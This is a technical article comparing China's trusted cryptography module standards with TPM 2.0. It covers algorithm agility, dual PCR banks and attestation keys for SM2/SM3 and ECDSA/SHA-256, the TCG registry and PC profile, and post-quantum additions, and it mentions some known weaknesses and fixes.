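The 2020 edition of GM/T 0012 is close to a new standard. According to its foreword, it deletes the old chapters 4 to 8 and adds a command chapter that "refers to" ISO/IEC 11889-3:2015, the volume of the international TPM 2.0 standard that defines commands. It also revises the data structures with reference to the TPM 2.0 volume that defines structures.

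The new commands have the prefix TCM2_ where TPM 2.0 has TPM2_. For example, TCM2_Startup starts the module and TCM2_Load loads a key. The chapters on sessions, objects, duplication, authorisation and storage follow TPM 2.0's order. General commands for hashing and symmetric encryption replaced the 2012 commands that had an algorithm in their names, such as TCM_SM3Start.

*GB/T 29829-2022* brought the same kind of interface into the national standard, and its drafters cited the adoption of Chinese algorithms and trusted computing technology in ISO standards. The 2023 edition of GM/T 0011 also adopted much of TPM 2.0's architecture. For example, a module now derives its main keys from secret random values called primary seeds, and changing a seed makes the keys derived from it unusable. The new edition also lists six kinds of attestation, from an outside body vouching for the module to the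 module signing its own PCR values. The Trusted Computing Group's description of TPM 2.0 lists the same six in the same order.

Several differences remain:

- The cryptographic algorithms in the Chinese standards' lists of required references are SM2, SM3 and SM4. TPM 2.0 also covers RSA, SHA-2 and AES.
- The 2020 drafters added requirements for SM2 encryption and decryption commands. The 2015 international text has such commands for RSA but none for general elliptic-curve encryption.
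- A TCM must support every command in GM/T 0012-2020. The main TPM 2.0 document leaves it to separate documents to choose which commands each kind of device must have.
- GM/T 0011-2023 still contains rules for the platform encryption key, which TPM 2.0 doesn't have.

A shared design does not guarantee that the same software will work with both chips. Their numerical command codes and message layouts would also have to match, and "refers to" does not necessarily mean that they do. Even if they did, a program that requests RSA or SHA-256 would fail on a module that has only the Chinese algorithms. A verifier would also need to recognise the certificate authority behind the module's endorsement key.

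### The Trusted Platform Control Module

Some Chinese researchers argued that changing the algorithms did not fix a deeper fault. The best known is Shen Changxiang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. *The Strategy of TC 3.0* sets out his programme, which aims to give computers "active immunity" through a protection system that runs alongside the ordinary system and does not wait for instructions from it.

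On an ordinary PC, the first code in measured boot is part of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. An attacker who can rewrite this code can send the TPM false measurements, and every later measurement depends on them. *A Novel Design of Trusted Platform Control Module* criticizes the TPM for this and calls it a "subordinate device". Because the TPM is passive, it also can't notice or stop an attack on a running program. A TCM has the same weaknesses, and Chinese writers group it with the TPM as the previous generation of trusted computing.

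Their remedy is the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM), which starts before the main processor and checks the firmware itself. It has its own processor, memory and software, and it uses a TCM for cryptography. openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module* describes a design for a Chinese version of Linux in which a central management platform sends the TPCM its protection policies and the reference values for approved software. The TPCM then measures the running computer and can act on the results.

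Huawei built a version of the TPCM for its Kunpeng servers and put it in the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that controls a server's power and already starts first. According to Kunpeng, fixed code in this controller measures the BIOS and boot loader using a TCM chip before the main processor may run anything, so an attacker who rewrites the BIOS can no longer falsify its first measurement.

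The reply to Shen is that the TPM's designers made it passive on purpose. Infineon (2008), a leading TPM maker, told customers that the chip cannot change how a computer boots or runs programs. Ryan (2009), in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) introduction*, adds that users must opt in to using the TPM. These limits addressed a common fear that trusted computing would let manufacturers control their customers' machines.

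Shen is right about the BIOS, but fixing that weakness does not require an active security chip. TPM 2.0 allows protected hardware to send the first measurement before the TPM's normal startup. In Huawei's design, the management controller does the checking while the TCM remains passive. Shen's case for an active chip is stronger for running software, which a quote does not cover.

However, a TPCM that monitors running software needs deep access to the host, so a flaw in it could expose the whole machine. Whoever sets its policy can also stop the computer from starting, which gives them more power than a dishonest TPM maker, who can forge reports about the computer.

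## How TPM 2.0 makes algorithms replaceable

TPM 2.0 gives every cryptographic algorithm a number, and its commands take those numbers as inputs, so one chip can work with both SHA-256 and China's SM3. This design, called algorithm agility, lets engineers replace or add an algorithm without redesigning the rest of the system. The Trusted Computing Group began this work in 2005 because SHA-1 was weakening and TPM 1.2 could not accommodate a replacement. China issued its first TCM specification two years later.

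### Why TPM 1.2 could not replace SHA-1

After researchers published the 2005 attack on SHA-1, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started to phase out the function in favour of the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256. Osborn and Challener write that the TPM committee started work on its next specification at the same time. Researchers also factored a 768-bit RSA key in 2009, and cryptographers disagreed about how strong TPM 1.2's 2048-bit RSA keys were.

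The attack on SHA-1 did little immediate harm to the TPM itself. The Trusted Computing Group's *SHA-1 Uses in TPM v1.2* reviews the chip's uses of the function and finds only one weak spot, an RSA signature command that may hash its input together with a value from outside the TPM's control. Elsewhere the TPM usually adds a fresh or secret random value before hashing, so an attacker cannot prepare two colliding inputs in advance. These protections apply only to hashes the TPM computes for its own purposes, not to a boot file that firmware hashes before sending the digest to the chip.

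The way TPM 1.2 used RSA to encrypt keys stored outside the TPM was the obstacle to adopting a new hash. All of a new key's secret data had to fit into a single RSA operation under its parent key, and a 2048-bit parent key limits that operation to 256 bytes.

TPM 1.2 saved space by encrypting only one of the two large primes that make up an RSA private key. The public key contains the product of the primes, so when software loaded the key again, the chip decrypted the one prime and divided the product by it to recover the other. Most of the remaining space went to hashes. RSA also needs random padding, which in TPM 1.2's scheme takes up the size of two digests plus two bytes.

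| Bytes needed to store a 2048-bit key | With SHA-1 | With SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| One prime | 128 | 128 |
| Password hashes for using and for moving the key | 40 | 64 |
| Hash of the key's public part | 20 | 32 |
| Type and length fields | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 193 | 229 |
| Space left after padding | 214 | 190 |

Osborn and Challener explain that the key structure no longer fitted because each SHA-256 digest is 12 bytes longer than a SHA-1 digest. Keeping SHA-1 for the padding alone would not have helped, because the structure would have been 229 bytes and the limit 214. The committee could have cut SHA-256's output to 160 bits, but that would have lost much of the strength it wanted from the new hash. It decided to change the key structure entirely.

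### Encrypting keys with a symmetric cipher

A TPM 2.0 contains a symmetric cipher, such as AES or SM4, and uses it to protect stored keys. A storage key is a key whose job is to protect other keys, and each one includes a secret random seed. When software asks for a new key under a storage key, the TPM does the following:

1. It creates the new key and computes its name, a digest of the key's public part.
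2. It derives an encryption key from the parent's seed and the new key's name.
3. It encrypts the private part of the new key with the parent's cipher.
4. It computes a keyed hash over the encrypted data and the name, using a second key derived from the same seed. Only someone who knows the seed can produce this value.
5. It returns the encrypted data and the keyed hash to the computer.

The second step looks like this, where KDF is a function that derives keys from a secret:

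`encryption key = KDF(parent's hash algorithm, parent's seed, "STORAGE", child's name)`

When the TPM later loads the key, it checks the keyed hash before decrypting anything. An attacker who sends the TPM slightly altered data therefore gets the same error each time and learns nothing from it.

A symmetric cipher can process data of any length, so the private part can hold an RSA prime, an elliptic-curve number or something longer, along with digests of any size. Osborn and Challener, writing about a draft, describe a slightly different arrangement in which the parent's public-key algorithm encrypts the symmetric key. In the published design, the TPM needs the parent's public key mainly when an owner moves a key to another chip and the first chip must send the second a secret.

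### Algorithm identifiers

With the size limit gone, the committee was able to move the names of particular algorithms out of the commands and into a separate list, the algorithm registry, which gives each algorithm a 16-bit number. These are some of the entries in the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023), in hexadecimal. Elliptic curves are numbered separately.

| Purpose | Common international choice | Chinese choice |
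|---|---|---|
| Hash | SHA-256: 000B | SM3: 0012 |
| Symmetric cipher | AES: 0006 | SM4: 0013 |
| Signature | ECDSA: 0018 | SM2: 001B |
| Elliptic curve | NIST P-256: 0003 | SM2 curve: 0020 |

TPM 1.2 structures could reserve 20 bytes for a digest because every digest used SHA-1. In TPM 2.0, data comes with an algorithm identifier wherever the algorithm can vary. For example, the identifier 0012 means that a 32-byte SM3 digest follows. Signing schemes work the same way. The documentation for wolfSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, lists two fields in *TPMT_SIG_SCHEME*, one for the scheme's identifier and one for its details. For ECDSA and SM2, the details identify the hash algorithm used with the signature.

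Adding an algorithm to the specification can therefore be as simple as allocating a number, but adding it to a chip is harder because the chip also needs code or circuits to run it. A TPM returns an error if it receives a number it does not support, and chips already in use cannot run a newly registered algorithm unless their makers can update the firmware.

The main TPM 2.0 document, known as a library specification, leaves the choice of algorithms for each kind of device to other documents. The latest version in the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* is 185, from March 2026.

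Suppose an American company's Beijing office has a laptop whose TPM supports the algorithms in both columns of the table. Two servers check the laptop before they let it onto their networks. The company's own server accepts only SHA-256 and ECDSA. The other server belongs to a Chinese ministry, one of the company's customers, and accepts only SM3 and SM2. The laptop has to satisfy both servers after starting once.

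### Names that carry their own hash

Each server needs a key on the laptop that signs quotes in a form it can check, so the laptop's TPM creates two attestation keys. Whoever creates a key chooses a full set of algorithms for it, including the hash that the TPM will use to compute the key's name:

`Name = hash identifier || H(public area)`

A key's public area contains its type, permitted uses, authorisation rules and the public key itself. The name of the company's attestation key is 000B followed by the SHA-256 digest of its public area, and the name of the ministry's key is 0012 followed by an SM3 digest. Changing the permitted uses of either key also changes its name.

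The TPM uses names wherever it must verify which key someone means. For example, a program that uses a password-protected key can send a keyed hash that covers both its command and the key's name, so malicious software between the program and the TPM cannot swap in a different key. Similarly, before a certification authority certifies an attestation key, it sends a challenge tied to that key's name, and only a TPM that holds a key with that name can answer.

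An authority that certifies the ministry's key must therefore be able to compute SM3. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025), which defines the TPM's commands, specifies that the TPM returns a key's name when software loads the key, to help callers that lack the right hash algorithm. An authority should not rely on the returned name, because it comes from the machine the authority is supposed to check.

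### PCR banks

A single register cannot serve both servers, because it holds the output of one hash function. TPM 2.0 therefore has PCR banks, each a set of PCRs that all use one hash algorithm. Register 4 exists once in the SHA-256 bank and again in the SM3 bank. If the laptop's firmware records only the operating system's loader there, the two registers hold:

`SHA-256 bank: PCR 4 = SHA-256(0 || SHA-256(loader))`

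`SM3 bank: PCR 4 = SM3(0 || SM3(loader))`

Both values are 256 bits long, but nobody can compute one from the other. The laptop has to hash the loader twice.

The firmware can hash the data itself and send the TPM one command with a list of digests, each labelled with its algorithm. The TPM extends each digest into the matching bank. Or the firmware can send the TPM the data, using one command for up to 1,024 bytes and a sequence of commands for anything larger. The TPM then hashes the data with every algorithm it supports and returns the labelled digests, which the firmware writes to the event log. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) illustrates this with a chip that supports SHA-256 and SM3.

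If the list contains no digest for a bank, the TPM leaves that bank unchanged, which can let an attacker forge a boot record. Suppose the laptop's firmware was written for the American market and sends only SHA-256 digests. The SM3 registers still hold zeros when the operating system starts, so malicious software could extend them with the SM3 digests of genuine firmware and a genuine loader. The ministry's server would then receive the same SM3 values that a genuine boot would produce. To prevent this, each stage of the boot has to measure into every bank that a verifier might use, or the computer maker has to switch off the unused banks.

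The computer's firmware can use a command to set which registers each bank contains, and the change takes effect the next time the TPM restarts. Some chips don't have enough memory to fill every bank at once. A bank of 24 registers with 32-byte digests takes up 768 bytes. A manufacturer may also ship a TPM with a fixed allocation of registers to banks.

### One start, two quotes

TPM 2.0 lets the creator of an ordinary signing key leave the signature scheme open, in which case the caller names a scheme with each signing request. But the creator of an attestation key must fix one scheme, and the TPM won't use the key with any other. The laptop therefore needs two attestation keys, one for ECDSA with SHA-256 and one for SM2 with SM3.

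The ministry's server checks the laptop as follows:

1. It sends a nonce and asks for registers 0, 2, 4 and 8 from the SM3 bank.
2. Software on the laptop passes the nonce and the selection to the TPM and names the SM2 attestation key. Apart from a length field, the selection is `0012 15 01 00`. The first number identifies the bank, and the rest is a string of bits with one bit for each of 24 registers. Bits 0, 2 and 4 make hexadecimal 15, and register 8 is the lowest bit of the next byte.
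3. The TPM joins the four register values end to end and hashes them with the hash from the key's signing scheme, in this case SM3.
4. It puts that digest into a report with the nonce and the selection, and signs the report with SM2.
5. The laptop sends the signed report with the event log and the certificates for the key.

The company's server runs the same exchange with the same command, but the selection begins with 000B and the TPM uses SHA-256 and ECDSA. Both quotes describe the same start.

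TPM 1.2 returned the register values along with the quote. With several banks, the values might not fit into the chip's response, so TPM 2.0 returns only their digest and software has to read the registers separately. A register can change between the two operations, so the software can read the registers before and after the quote, or compare them with the quoted digest and ask again if they do not match.

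Each server needs its own set of material to judge the result:

| What the verifier needs | Company's server | Ministry's server |
|---|---|---|
| To repeat the hashes in the log | SHA-256 | SM3 |
| To check the signature | ECDSA on the P-256 curve | SM2 on the SM2 curve |
| To trust the signing key | A certificate authority it recognises for the ECDSA key | A certificate authority it recognises for the SM2 key |
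| To judge the software | SHA-256 digests of approved software | SM3 digests of approved software |

The last two rows are likely to cause the most trouble. If a software publisher releases only SHA-256 digests, the ministry has to obtain the files and hash them itself. An attestation key's certificate depends on an endorsement key. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0* (2024) has included endorsement key templates for both the P-256 and SM2 curves since 2018. A TPM derives these keys from an internal seed, so one chip can have both, but someone has to certify each key.

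The company's server can verify that a key it recognises signed certain SHA-256 values. The quote does not show whether the ministry recognises the chip's manufacturer, which software the ministry approves, or whether the laptop has a working SM3 bank. The ministry likewise cannot see the company's decisions. This is useful for two parties who do not trust each other, since neither has to adopt the other's algorithms, certificate authorities or list of approved software.

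However, algorithm agility addresses a government's concerns about foreign algorithms but not about foreign manufacturing, because both servers still depend on the same chip and the same first block of firmware. A manufacturer that kept copies of both endorsement keys could deceive both servers, and firmware that sent false measurements would corrupt both banks.

The bank and the signature scheme are also separate choices. The laptop could use its SM2 key to sign a quote of the SHA-256 registers, and the TPM would hash the SHA-256 values with SM3. A server that accepted this quote would need to support both families of algorithms, and a serious break in either hash could let a forger deceive it. A careful verifier specifies both the bank and the signature scheme, and refuses a SHA-1 bank, which a computer might keep for old software.

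### One signing operation for many schemes

ECDSA and SM2 each need their own code in the chip because their signing equations differ. For anonymous attestation, the committee found a solution that needs less separate code for each scheme. TPM 1.2 had special commands for one RSA-based scheme. Cryptographers later proposed several schemes based on elliptic curves, and Chen and Li showed how a single set of TPM 2.0 commands could support more than one of them. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues describe these commands, and call the idea behind them "rather beautiful", in *One TPM to Bind Them All*.

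In the notation of the SM2 example, with private key d and public key P = dG, the commands work in outline as follows:

1. Create makes d and P.
2. Commit makes the TPM pick a secret random number r and return the point E = rG.
3. Hash takes the message and E, together with any other values the chosen scheme needs, and gives a number c. The TPM marks c as safe to sign.
4. Sign returns s = (r + cd) mod n.

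Anyone can then check that sG = E + cP, because (r + cd)G = rG + c(dG). On the toy curve from the SM2 example, with d = 7, r = 5 and c = 6, the TPM returns E = (9, 16) and s = 47 mod 19 = 9. Both 9G and E + 6P equal (7, 6).

Software on the main processor turns these numbers into a signature in the chosen scheme. The TPM needs no information about which scheme is used. The same commands support two families of anonymous attestation based on different mathematical assumptions, as well as U-Prove, a system for digital credentials.

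This flexibility introduced a weakness. Some of the schemes require the host computer to supply its own point Q in place of G. The TPM then returns E = rQ, and the host can compute:

`(sQ − E) / c = dQ`

The host now has dQ, the point Q multiplied by the secret key d. It can submit dQ as the next point to get d²Q, then submit that to get d³Q, and so on. A long sequence of these points makes d easier to find. According to Camenisch and colleagues, a 256-bit curve of the type used for these schemes should offer 128 bits of security but may offer only 85 under this attack. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *DAA-related APIs in TPM 2.0 revisited*, measured the practical impact and put the loss at 13 bits, which is much smaller but still matters for a chip meant to protect keys.

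Xi and colleagues also found that Chen and Li's security proof was wrong, and proposed a repair in which the TPM adds its own random number to each signature. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues objected that a sabotaged chip could hide information, such as the secret key, in that number. They designed commands that avoid both problems with few changes to the specification, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted some of them.

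Xi's team worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the others at companies and universities in Europe and the United States. They could correct one another because the commands were public. The episode also suggests that a general-purpose command is harder to prove secure than a command for one scheme, since the proof has to cover everything a caller might do with it. The security profile for certifying PC TPMs (Common Criteria, 2025) records that anonymous attestation became an optional package in 2021.

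### Finding out what a chip supports

Software written for TPM 1.2 could assume RSA and SHA-1, but software for TPM 2.0 has to check which algorithms the chip implements. It can do so with the command TPM2_GetCapability, which also returns the elliptic curves the chip supports and the registers in each bank. Another command returns the constants that define a given curve.

A TPM must have a bank for each hash it implements, but the bank may contain no registers. A chip can therefore list SM3 among its algorithms and have no SM3 record of the boot, so the laptop's software has to check the banks as well as the list of algorithms. If software requests a quote of missing SM3 registers, the TPM drops them from the selection and signs what remains, which may be nothing, without reporting an error. The ministry's server can detect the problem only by comparing the selection in the signed quote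 with the one it requested.

The company's server also needs its own list of acceptable algorithms, rather than letting the laptop decide which to use. If the server accepted whatever the laptop claimed to support, malicious software could claim that the chip had only SHA-1.

### Storage keys and the weakest algorithm

When a chip supports several algorithms, its owner can pair a strong one with a weak one. A strong key stored under a weak parent key is only as safe as the parent. The Trusted Computing Group requires a symmetric key to be at least as strong as the public-key algorithm it accompanies. A 2048-bit RSA key counts as 112 bits of security and a 256-bit elliptic-curve key as 128, so AES with a 128-bit key is enough for either. AES with a 128-bit key is not recommended for a 384-bit curve. SM4 supports only 128-bit keys, so it suits SM2's 256-bit curve but can't use a longer key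 to match a larger curve.

One rule limits weak combinations further down the tree. If a storage key cannot move to another parent, it must use the same hash for its name and the same symmetric cipher settings as its parent, or the TPM will not create it. In the draft that Osborn and Challener describe, the rule covered all the algorithms, including the public-key algorithm. The committee dropped the public-key check in version 1.38, published in 2016. The change fits how the chip stores keys, since the parent's cipher and hash protect the child while both remain on the same TPM.

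Under this rule, the TPM only checks whether the child's algorithms are the same as the parent's, so nobody has to rank algorithms by strength. Osborn and Challener note that people do not necessarily agree on how strong each algorithm is, and the American company and the Chinese ministry might well disagree about AES and SM4. On the laptop, the rule produces separate branches of storage keys, one using AES and SHA-256 and the other using SM4 and SM3.

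Keys that do not protect other keys, called leaf keys, are exempt. The company's ECDSA attestation key is a leaf, so someone could create it under an SM4 storage key. The company would then depend on SM4 after all, because anyone who broke the cipher could recover the attestation key and forge quotes. The TPM allows this, but the company can detect it. When the TPM creates a key, it also records the storage keys above it, and it can sign a statement that the record is genuine. The company can ask for the record and the signed statement before it certifies the key.

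### What agility costs

Every additional algorithm needs code or circuits, tests and usually some certification work, on a chip that has to stay cheap. Adding an algorithm can also affect the whole chip. For example, the TPM keeps secret values that it uses to recognise its own earlier results, and their recommended size depends on the longest digest and symmetric key the chip supports. For a TPM with SHA-256 and AES-128, the recommended size is 256 bits per value. If the maker adds AES-256, it rises to 512 bits, even for an owner who never uses the longer key.

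Agility also works only for algorithms that fit the existing commands. ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, signs a whole message instead of a digest, so the Trusted Computing Group had to add new commands for it. SM2 was easier to add because it signs a digest, as ECDSA does.

The most serious drawback is that two chips can both follow the library specification and have no algorithm in common. Suppose the laptop breaks and the Beijing office replaces it with one whose TPM supports only SM2, SM3 and SM4. The ministry's server would accept the new machine once it had the right certificates, but the company's server could not check its quotes. If the old TPM had supported only SHA-256, AES and ECDSA, the owner could not have moved a key to the new one either, because the old chip could not encrypt anything to the new chip's SM2 storage key, and the new chip could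 not compute the old key's name.

A program often needs to send the TPM a secret, such as a password for a new key, without exposing it to other software. The program normally encrypts the secret with a cipher that the TPM also supports. TPM 2.0 also offers a simple cipher built from a hash function, so the program and the chip need to share only that hash function. A program that has only SHA-256 still cannot use this cipher with a chip that has only SM3.

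The library specification cannot solve this on its own, because any algorithm it required in every TPM might be rejected by some government. The Trusted Computing Group instead makes algorithms compulsory in platform profiles, companion documents that each cover one kind of device. The latest draft for PCs is the *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025). Two PCs that follow the same profile will share at least the algorithms it requires. A government that wants its own algorithms in ordinary PCs therefore needs them included in the profile as well as numbered in the registry.

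## How national algorithms are admitted and made mandatory

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) sets an algorithm's status in three documents. The algorithm registry assigns it a number. The library specification defines the commands and data structures that work with it. A platform profile determines whether every TPM in a given kind of device must support the algorithm.

SM2, SM3 and SM4 have algorithm identifiers and work with the TPM 2.0 library's commands, but the PC profile leaves them optional. A PC maker can ship a conforming TPM without any Chinese algorithm, but it must include RSA, AES and SHA-256.

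### The registry's classes

The Trusted Computing Group puts every registered algorithm in one of three classes:

- Assigned: the algorithm has a number, so other specifications can refer to it. Every algorithm starts here.
- TCG Standard: at least one TCG specification that uses the registry makes the algorithm mandatory.
- TCG Legacy: the TCG keeps the number for compatibility or historical reasons and wants users to move to something else.

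The table gives the classes from the August 2023 registry and the status of each algorithm in the December 2025 draft of the PC profile.

| Algorithm | Number | Registry class | PC profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM2 | 001B | Assigned | Optional |
| SM2 curve | 0020 | Assigned | Optional |
| SM3 | 0012 | Assigned | Optional |
| SM4 | 0013 | Assigned | Optional |
| Camellia, a Japanese cipher | 0026 | Assigned | Optional |
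| SHA3-256 | 0027 | Assigned | Optional |
| AES | 0006 | TCG Standard | Mandatory |
| SHA-256 | 000B | TCG Standard | Mandatory |
| SHA-1 | 0004 | TCG Standard | Not allowed |

The Trusted Computing Group issued version 2.0 of the registry in July 2025. The algorithm numbers should be the same, because chips already in use depend on them. The classes of the Chinese algorithms probably haven't changed either, since the PC profile drafted afterwards still doesn't require those algorithms.

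An algorithm's class reflects whether a specification requires it and has little to do with its strength. In August 2023, SHA-1 was still a TCG Standard algorithm, 18 years after the attack that prompted work on TPM 2.0, while SM3 and the newer American SHA-3 were only Assigned. No algorithm had yet moved to the Legacy class.

The TCG adds algorithms to its list based on its members' needs. It states that it "does not perform cryptographic analysis of algorithms" and that listing one does not endorse its use. This makes it easier for companies from rival states to share a list. An American member can accept the listing of SM4 without vouching for the cipher, and a Chinese member can do the same for AES. But a buyer cannot tell from the listing whether an algorithm is safe. The TCG tells product makers to study the research and decide for themselves, which is difficult for a small company.

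### China's algorithms

Osborn and Challener write that China had to publish its algorithms before the TCG would include them in TPM 2.0. Every registry entry names a document that defines the algorithm, and without that document a foreign company could not build a chip that uses SM2 or check an SM2 signature. China had been less open about the Trusted Cryptography Module itself, and by 2013 it had published only part of the specification for the module's software interface.

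The first public draft of TPM 2.0 included the Chinese algorithms, but in 2013 TCG members were still debating whether to keep them in the final version. Osborn and Challener do not report who objected or why.

The Trusted Computing Group kept SM2, SM3 and SM4 in its registry, but in January 2020 it changed the documents the registry cites to define them. The registry now cites Chinese national standards for SM2 and SM4, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 10118-3:2018, for SM3. Because it cites specific dated editions of the Chinese standards, a later Chinese revision does not automatically change what a TPM must do.

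The same update listed encryption and key exchange as uses of SM2, along with signatures. One number therefore covers three uses, and software has to work out from context which is meant. The American counterparts for signatures and key exchange, ECDSA and ECDH, have separate numbers.

### Recognition by ISO and IEC

The international TPM standard of 2015 included all three Chinese algorithms before ISO and IEC added them to their cryptography standards. SM3 joined ISO/IEC 10118-3 in 2018, SM2's signature scheme joined ISO/IEC 14888-3 the same year, and SM4 joined ISO/IEC 18033-3 through an amendment in 2021.

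In 2023 the registry still cited Chinese standards for SM2 and SM4. The SM2 citation makes sense because ISO/IEC 14888-3 covers only signatures, while the Chinese standard also covers encryption and key exchange.

International recognition gives a foreign company a text it can cite without relying on China's regulator, but it does not oblige any government to accept the algorithms or any chip maker to support them.

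### Endorsement keys for SM2

An endorsement key template is a list of settings, such as the curve and the hash. A TPM always produces the same key from the same template and internal seed. If manufacturers chose their own settings for SM2, general-purpose software would lack the settings needed to recreate the key that a chip's certificate describes.

The Trusted Computing Group published its first endorsement key profile for TPM 2.0 in November 2014 but added an SM2 template only in December 2018, according to the change history in its *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2024). For those four years there was no standard way to identify a chip with an SM2 key. The template uses the SM2 curve for the key, SM3 for the key's name and SM4 to protect the keys stored under it, so the endorsement key uses no Western algorithm.

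A public draft from July 2024 adds an SM2 endorsement key for signing and versions of both keys tied to the TPM's firmware. The TCG thanks contributors from Google, Infineon, Intel, Microsoft, the US government and others, but lists no Chinese company. Companies outside China seem to be doing at least some of the work to keep SM2 usable.

### Russia's algorithms

In 2013 Osborn and Challener reported that Russia banned TPMs and had no equivalent of its own. Russia's commercial algorithms were public, but the standards left out certain critical parameters, presumably because the government wanted to keep the most secure choices to itself. As a result, implementations of the same algorithm differed, and the TCG could not standardise it.

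Russia's old block cipher, GOST 28147-89, illustrates the difficulty. Like SM4, it uses lookup tables to replace parts of the data, but the standard did not specify which tables. Two chips with different tables would produce different ciphertexts from the same message and key. Software could not have determined from a single registry number which tables a chip used.

This objection no longer applies to Russia's newer standards. The Streebog hash function, from 2012, is fully specified, and the 2015 cipher standard fixes the lookup tables. In 2016 Russian engineers published curves for the national signature scheme in RFC 7836. Streebog is also included in ISO/IEC 10118-3:2018, which the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) cites for SM3. Yet the TCG listed no Russian algorithm in August 2023, and the PC profile drafted in December 2025 includes none.

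Lack of demand is a more likely explanation today. The TCG registers what its members need, and a country that bans TPMs and makes no equivalent gives chip makers little reason to ask for a number for its algorithms. China had a large PC market, its own chip makers and rules that required its algorithms. Publication was necessary for China's success, but it probably would not have been enough without that market.

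### What the PC profile requires

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) marks algorithms in its PC profile as mandatory, recommended, optional, deprecated or not allowed. Any algorithm missing from the profile's list is optional, so a newly registered one can go into a conforming PC chip without a change to the profile. The TCG has since published version 1.07 of the profile, and its *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026) confirms that unlisted algorithms are optional and does not change the status of the Chinese algorithms.

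The mandatory list has grown to include stronger cryptography. Version 1.03 in 2017 required AES with 256-bit keys, version 1.04 in 2020 added SHA-384 and the American P-384 curve, and version 1.05 required RSA with 3072-bit keys. Some of these choices clearly follow American guidance. The TCG pairs RSA-3072 endorsement keys with SHA-384 and AES-256 because the US National Security Agency's recommended suite does, and it made one RSA encryption scheme optional after the US standards institute, NIST, deprecated it.

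A TPM that supports only Chinese algorithms therefore cannot conform to the PC profile. China's approval scheme most likely required security chips to include the Chinese algorithms. A manufacturer that wants both PC profile conformance and Chinese approval has to include both sets, while one that sells only outside China needs just the Western set.

The rules for PCR banks also favour the Western algorithms. Every PC TPM must support SHA-256 and SHA-384. A chip may have only one bank, which uses SHA-384 by default, though the computer's firmware can assign it to any other hash the chip supports. To serve both the American company and the Chinese ministry in the earlier example, a chip would need two banks, and the firmware would have to turn on the SM3 bank.

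Endorsement certificates have a similar limit. The profile does not require manufacturers to install any, but those that do must include one for an RSA-3072 or P-384 key. They may install an SM2 certificate only in addition to that one.

The registry admits the Chinese algorithms on the same terms as algorithms such as AES, but the profile does not treat the two sets equally. A fair argument for keeping the Chinese algorithms optional is that a mandatory algorithm adds cost to every PC, including the many that will never contact a Chinese server, and that some governments would object to having it at all. The same argument could also apply to AES in China.

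A profile for another kind of device could make the Chinese algorithms mandatory, and the TCG would then reclassify them as TCG Standard. It had not reclassified them by August 2023, so no profile had made them mandatory by then. The requirement to use them still came from Chinese regulation.

### The post-quantum algorithms

A large quantum computer could break RSA, ECDSA and SM2, so every TPM will eventually need new public-key algorithms. In March 2026 the Trusted Computing Group released version 1.85 (also written 185) of the library specification, which supports two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

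ML-DSA produces signatures and can replace ECDSA in attestation keys. ML-KEM can replace RSA in endorsement keys. With RSA, a certification authority chooses a secret and encrypts it with the TPM's public key. With ML-KEM, the authority instead uses the public key to generate a random secret and a ciphertext from which the TPM can recover that secret. The authority can then encrypt its challenge with the secret.

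The existing commands did not cover all of this. In a 2025 code submission to the open-source TPM software wolfTPM, the developer aidangarske lists eight new commands. Two create and recover shared secrets. Four let the TPM sign or verify a whole message that arrives in pieces, as ML-DSA requires. The other two sign and verify digests.

The new algorithms also produce far more data. An SM2 signature or an ECDSA signature on the P-256 curve is 64 bytes. The PC profile accepts either of two ML-DSA sizes as a minimum, and their signatures are 3,309 and 4,627 bytes. According to wolfSSL's *Full Release Overview*, the company's software TPM doubles its command buffer from 4,096 to 8,192 bytes when either size is in use. The new PC profile also extends one of the standard interfaces between the TPM and the rest of the PC to carry larger messages, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG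 PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* page.

Certificates also grow, so the Trusted Computing Group requires a PC TPM to accept a single stored item of at least 8,500 bytes, enough for an ML-DSA-signed certificate for the largest ML-KEM endorsement key. The chip must also be able to hold two ML-DSA keys of the largest size it supports in working memory at once.

Private keys are an exception, because a TPM can store a short seed and regenerate the full key from it. The seed takes 32 bytes for ML-DSA and 64 for ML-KEM. In the TCG's example allocation of a chip's permanent storage, two RSA-3072 keys take up 6,144 of the 6,896 bytes set aside for keys, and five post-quantum keys take up 256.

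New commands can also introduce security flaws. A TPM will not use an attestation key to sign outside data that starts with the marker reserved for its own reports, since otherwise software could get a forged report signed. In an early version of wolfTPM's new code, a caller using one form of ML-DSA could bypass this check by sending the forged report in the first piece of a message and finishing with an empty piece. The developers fixed this flaw before merging the code in April 2026. Their reviews had also found more than a dozen other problems, although some concerned only which error code the software returned.

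SM2 caused far less trouble, partly because its keys and signatures are the same size as ECDSA's on a 256-bit curve. Algorithm agility worked well for China partly because its algorithms closely resembled the ones the TPM committee already had in mind.

Version 1.07 of the PC profile makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA mandatory. The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) defines a "PQC-ready" TPM as one that meets this profile. A chip may include other post-quantum algorithms and keep the label, but they cannot replace the NIST ones. In August 2026 the group was still preparing its certification programme for these chips, so buyers had to rely on manufacturers' claims.

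### China's post-quantum programme

China is developing its own replacements. In February 2025 its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited cryptographers worldwide to propose new public-key algorithms, hash functions and block ciphers that resist quantum computers. An earlier contest run by the Chinese Association for Cryptologic Research ended in January 2020. Its top prizes went to lattice-based schemes, the same broad family as ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

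The Trusted Computing Group's announcements of version 1.85 and the new PC profile mention no Chinese post-quantum algorithm, and there is no public sign that anyone has proposed one for the registry. A proposal could exist without outsiders knowing, because the group shares working drafts only with members until it opens them for public review.

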